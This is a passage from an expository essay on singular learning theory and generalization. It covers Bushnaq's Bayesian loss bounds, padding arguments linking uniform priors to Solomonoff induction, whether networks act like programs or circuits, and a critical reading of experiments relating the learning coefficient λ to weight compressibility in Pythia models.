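A coin-flip example shows how much the averaging tightens the bound. Suppose the coin is fair and the single parameter is the log-odds of heads, with a uniform prior from −5 to 5. Over 10,000 flips, Bushnaq's bound on the excess loss is 16.1 bits, and the averaged bound is 8.7 bits. The true expected excess is about 6.9 bits.

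### Data that change

Watanabe's theorems assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. They don't cover Bushnaq's example of a classifier that learns from pictures of animals outdoors and then has to label animals indoors. His own derivation doesn't depend on where the inputs come from, because the settings it keeps match w* on every input. If w* works on both outdoor and indoor pictures, the bound covers the whole sequence.

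In exchange, C has to cover inputs that may never occur. If inputs can be arbitrarily large, C can even be infinite. For example, if a classifier's log-odds are w·x, even a tiny change in w changes the log-odds a lot at some large enough x. Bushnaq suggests leaving out inputs that we are confident the classifier won't receive, such as images above a certain brightness.

The bound also limits only the total loss. If the limit is 1,000 bits, the learner could predict perfectly outdoors and then lose all 1,000 bits on the first indoor pictures. The bound holds only if the learner keeps updating on the correct indoor labels, so it gives no guarantee for a network trained outdoors, frozen and then used indoors, which is the situation people usually worry about.

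### Programs with unused bits

Bushnaq modelled the bound on an older result about programs. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting with all possible programs at once, giving a program of length L a prior weight of 2^(−L). This prior favours short programs by design, while Bushnaq uses a padding argument to derive nearly the same preference from a uniform prior.

Bits that never run can take any value without changing a program's output, as in Buzaglo and colleagues' example of random programs. In *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?*, a 1,000-bit program has nearly 2^1000 padded copies among 2,000-bit programs, while a program that needs all 2,000 bits has no other copies. A uniform prior over 2,000-bit programs therefore favours the shorter program's output by about the same factor as Solomonoff's explicit penalty.

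However, the standard prior doesn't count simplicity twice. One reply pointed out that the longer program has padded versions too, so the ratio between the two stays at about 2^1000. Another noted that the number of programs grows exponentially with length, so any probability distribution over all of them has to fall at least exponentially with length. The length penalty is therefore less of an extra assumption than it looks.

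If a Bayesian learner has a uniform prior over programs of a fixed length, its total loss is at most the loss of any reference program plus the length of that program's shortest version. Program length replaces C, and the bound has no tolerance term because programs are discrete. Bushnaq shows that the bound still holds if the programs have limited time and memory, which makes the learner computable.

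The padding argument shows that a short program has many copies, but it doesn't show the converse, that a function with many copies has a short program. Leon Lang discusses this gap in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* (2025). The usual proof of the converse relies on checking which programs give a particular output. No algorithm can check in general whether two programs agree on infinitely many inputs, so Lang thinks the converse probably fails for functions with infinitely many inputs. The coding bound on P(f) avoids the problem by considering only finitely many inputs.

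### Do networks work like programs?

Spare parameters might play the same role in a network as unused bits in a program. Bushnaq states two conjectures about this:

- A learner that uses programs predicts almost as well as any setting w* of a network. Its extra loss is at most C(w*, ε), plus the bits needed to describe the architecture, plus a tolerance term.
- A learner that uses a network predicts almost as well as any program. Its extra loss is at most the program's length, plus the bits needed to build a general-purpose computer out of the network's weights, plus a tolerance term.

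Bushnaq expects something like the conjecture about programs imitating networks to hold, because a computer can simulate a network. The conjecture about networks imitating programs matters more for generalization, because it would guarantee simple functions a minimum share of parameter space, and the coding bound doesn't. Bushnaq thinks this second conjecture is false for architectures in general. The bound on the learner's loss applies to any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and a uniform prior over polynomials probably doesn't behave much like a uniform prior over programs.

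It might hold for networks that can run programs, such as recurrent networks, which feed their own state back in at each step, or transformers that write out intermediate steps and read them again. Bushnaq tried to prove it for transformers but got stuck on the padding, the bits a program leaves unused. In the discussion of *From SLT to AIT*, he describes storing each bit of a program in one ReLU neuron. If the program is short, a large negative bias can switch off the neurons it doesn't need, and their other weights can then vary a good deal. But the bias has to stay negative and the weights can't be large enough to overcome it, so these parameters are less free than a program's unused bits, which can take any value.

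An earlier sketch, *Proof idea*, gives a construction in which each bit of program removes some of the parameters' freedom, and the amount removed grows with the transformer's width and the number of bits per parameter. At a width of 1,000 and 16 bits per parameter, each bit of program removes at least tens of thousands of bits of freedom. A rule that a programmer could write in 100 bits would then allow millions of bits of extra loss. Bushnaq believed that a better construction could remove most of this factor. A transformer may also well be able to make the same predictions in a way that uses up less freedom than simulating a computer.

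In the same discussion, Murfet doubted that the argument makes λ a measure of program length. If a program leaves some of its storage unused, the corresponding weights can vary without changing the output, which lowers λ. So the program's length sets an upper limit on λ, up to a constant factor and the overhead of the simulated computer. But other things can also lower λ, such as the program correcting its own errors.

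### Programs or circuits?

Ordinary feedforward networks have no loops, so Bushnaq suggested that their λ reflects circuit size rather than program length. A circuit can be far larger than the equivalent program because it needs separate components for each pass through a loop.

The padding argument may not carry over to circuits. A reply to Bushnaq, *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes with sth like solomonoff*, asks whether a uniform prior over circuits up to some size favours small circuits the way a uniform prior over long programs favours short ones. The commenter suspects that the answer depends on which components are allowed and on the maximum size.

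Two results from the section on the function prior answer part of this. Under Berchenko's guarantee, random logical formulas favour functions that need few gates, however large the formulas are. In Buzaglo and colleagues' example, copying a teacher with 10,010 weights requires fixing 11,000 of the student's weights, so padding adds only about 10 percent to the teacher's description length. But formulas can't reuse intermediate results as circuits can, and the student's overhead grows with depth.

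The same commenter doubts that Bayesian learning with a network generalizes well in most cases. A rough calculation suggested that, on functions of binary digits, learning with an infinitely wide network is more like fitting a polynomial than like favoring small circuits. If that is right, a proof of good generalization can't cover all networks. However, the infinite-width posterior that Mingard and colleagues sampled did well on handwritten digits, so infinitely wide networks can generalize well on some tasks.

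Even a proof for Bayesian learners might not apply to gradient descent. In a dialogue with Bushnaq, *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Kaarel Hänni and Vaintrob give the example of learning which subset of the input digits determines a parity. Specifying a subset of 100 digits takes 100 bits, and simple linear algebra can identify it from little more than 100 examples, but gradient descent struggles to. Vaintrob concludes that training finds solutions it can reach through a series of small improvements, which often excludes the solution with the most prior weight.

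### Measuring compressibility

*Compressibility Measures Complexity*, by Hoogland, Lau, Murfet and others, connects λ to message length. A sender first transmits one of the model's distributions and then uses it to encode n examples. The paper proves that some code of this kind is longer than the ideal code, which uses the true distribution, by only λ log n − (m−1) log log n plus a bounded term. The two logarithmic terms are the complexity penalty from the free energy formula.

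The proof covers parameter space with a finite list of distributions, spaced so that every parameter setting is within about 1/n of one on the list. Distributions that cover more volume get shorter codewords, with lengths of about −log V(1/n). A spacing of 100/n would shorten the codeword by only λ log 100, but could lengthen the encoded data by an amount proportional to 100. The theorem assumes that the model contains the true distribution and that the examples are independent. The paper calls the independence assumption a severe weakness for language.

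The experiments used Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at different stages of training. The researchers rounded every weight to one of a set of evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. Models with a higher estimated λ needed more values. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, a straight line fit the relationship with an R² of at least 0.98.

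Other forms of compression gave less clear results. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, compressibility mostly fell as λ rose, but it levelled off late in training for the largest model. Adding noise in proportion to each weight gave the expected pattern, while adding the same amount of noise to every weight gave a more complicated one. The curves for removing attention heads were too irregular to compare with λ.

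The number of levels and λ both rise during training, so the close fit between them is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper notes that the plot of the number of levels against training steps looks much like the plot against λ. A better test would compare networks that are at the same stage of training but differ in λ.

The formula that motivates the experiment also doesn't predict the result very well. It gives about (λ/d)·log₂(1/t) bits per weight, where d is the number of weights, and the estimates of λ are only in the hundreds. With λ = 500, a billion weights and t = 0.5, that is 0.0000005 bits per weight, but rounding needs at least one. At such a coarse tolerance, nearly all the bits must come from the constant that the formula leaves out, which is the starting height of the curve. The formula also makes the logarithm of the number of levels proportional to λ, while the straight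 lines fit the number itself.

The formula also assumes that a grid cell fits inside the low-loss region whenever the cell's volume is no larger than the region's. Suppose the loss is w₁², so w₂ has no effect. The low-loss region is then a long strip of width 2√t, and an even grid needs about ½·log₂(1/t) bits for each parameter. The formula gives half of that because it assumes the region is a square of the same area.

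Curvature offers a simpler explanation of the correlation. If the loss is roughly quadratic, rounding the weights raises it in proportion to its total curvature. The paper's sampler also pulls strongly back towards the trained weights. At the paper's settings, if the sampler has time to settle, a direction in which the loss has second derivative h adds about h/20 to the estimated λ when h is well below 10. Both measurements would then track curvature, even in a regular model. They may still measure something useful about complexity, but the experiment doesn't show that singularities produce the correlation.

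### What singularities add

*My impression of singular learning theory* describes a version of the theory without singularities. Computers store each parameter with finite precision, so there are finitely many parameter settings, and we can count how many compute each function. A function's complexity is minus the logarithm of the fraction of settings that compute it. The essay's question is what the full theory adds to this version.

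One answer in the discussion was that the theory also predicts which setting the learner chooses. Suppose the model is θ₁θ₂x and the target is zero. Every setting on either axis computes zero, but the posterior eventually concentrates where the axes cross. This could matter if training stops slightly short of the target. At (0.01, 0.01) the model computes 0.0001x, but at (0.01, 1) it computes 0.01x, which is a hundred times further from zero. The essay's author replied that counting settings that compute nearly the same function also picks out the crossing, and doubted that the smooth limit matters for generalization, since networks have moved to lower-precision numbers without generalizing noticeably worse.

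If we knew V(t) at every tolerance, λ would add no information, because it is the slope of that curve. But nobody can measure the whole curve for a large network, and even its height at one tolerance is hard to estimate. The geometry of singularities explains why the curve eventually becomes nearly straight. It also lets mathematicians calculate the slope exactly for some networks, such as Watanabe's linear ones, without sampling. Another commenter said that the volume definition of λ requires only calculus, and that algebraic geometry is needed to compute it.

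Bushnaq gives singular learning theory a similarly limited role in a comment that begins *The RLCT =λ first-order term for in-distribution generalization error*. He thinks it describes how a prior over parameters becomes a prior over functions, and shows that individual functions can still have a reasonable share of the prior probability in a huge network. He doesn't think it explains why a Gaussian prior over a transformer's weights should be a good prior about the world. A commenter who had argued that the prior was almost irrelevant later changed position because of the padding argument, and now regards the theory as a way to study that argument quantitatively in continuous models.
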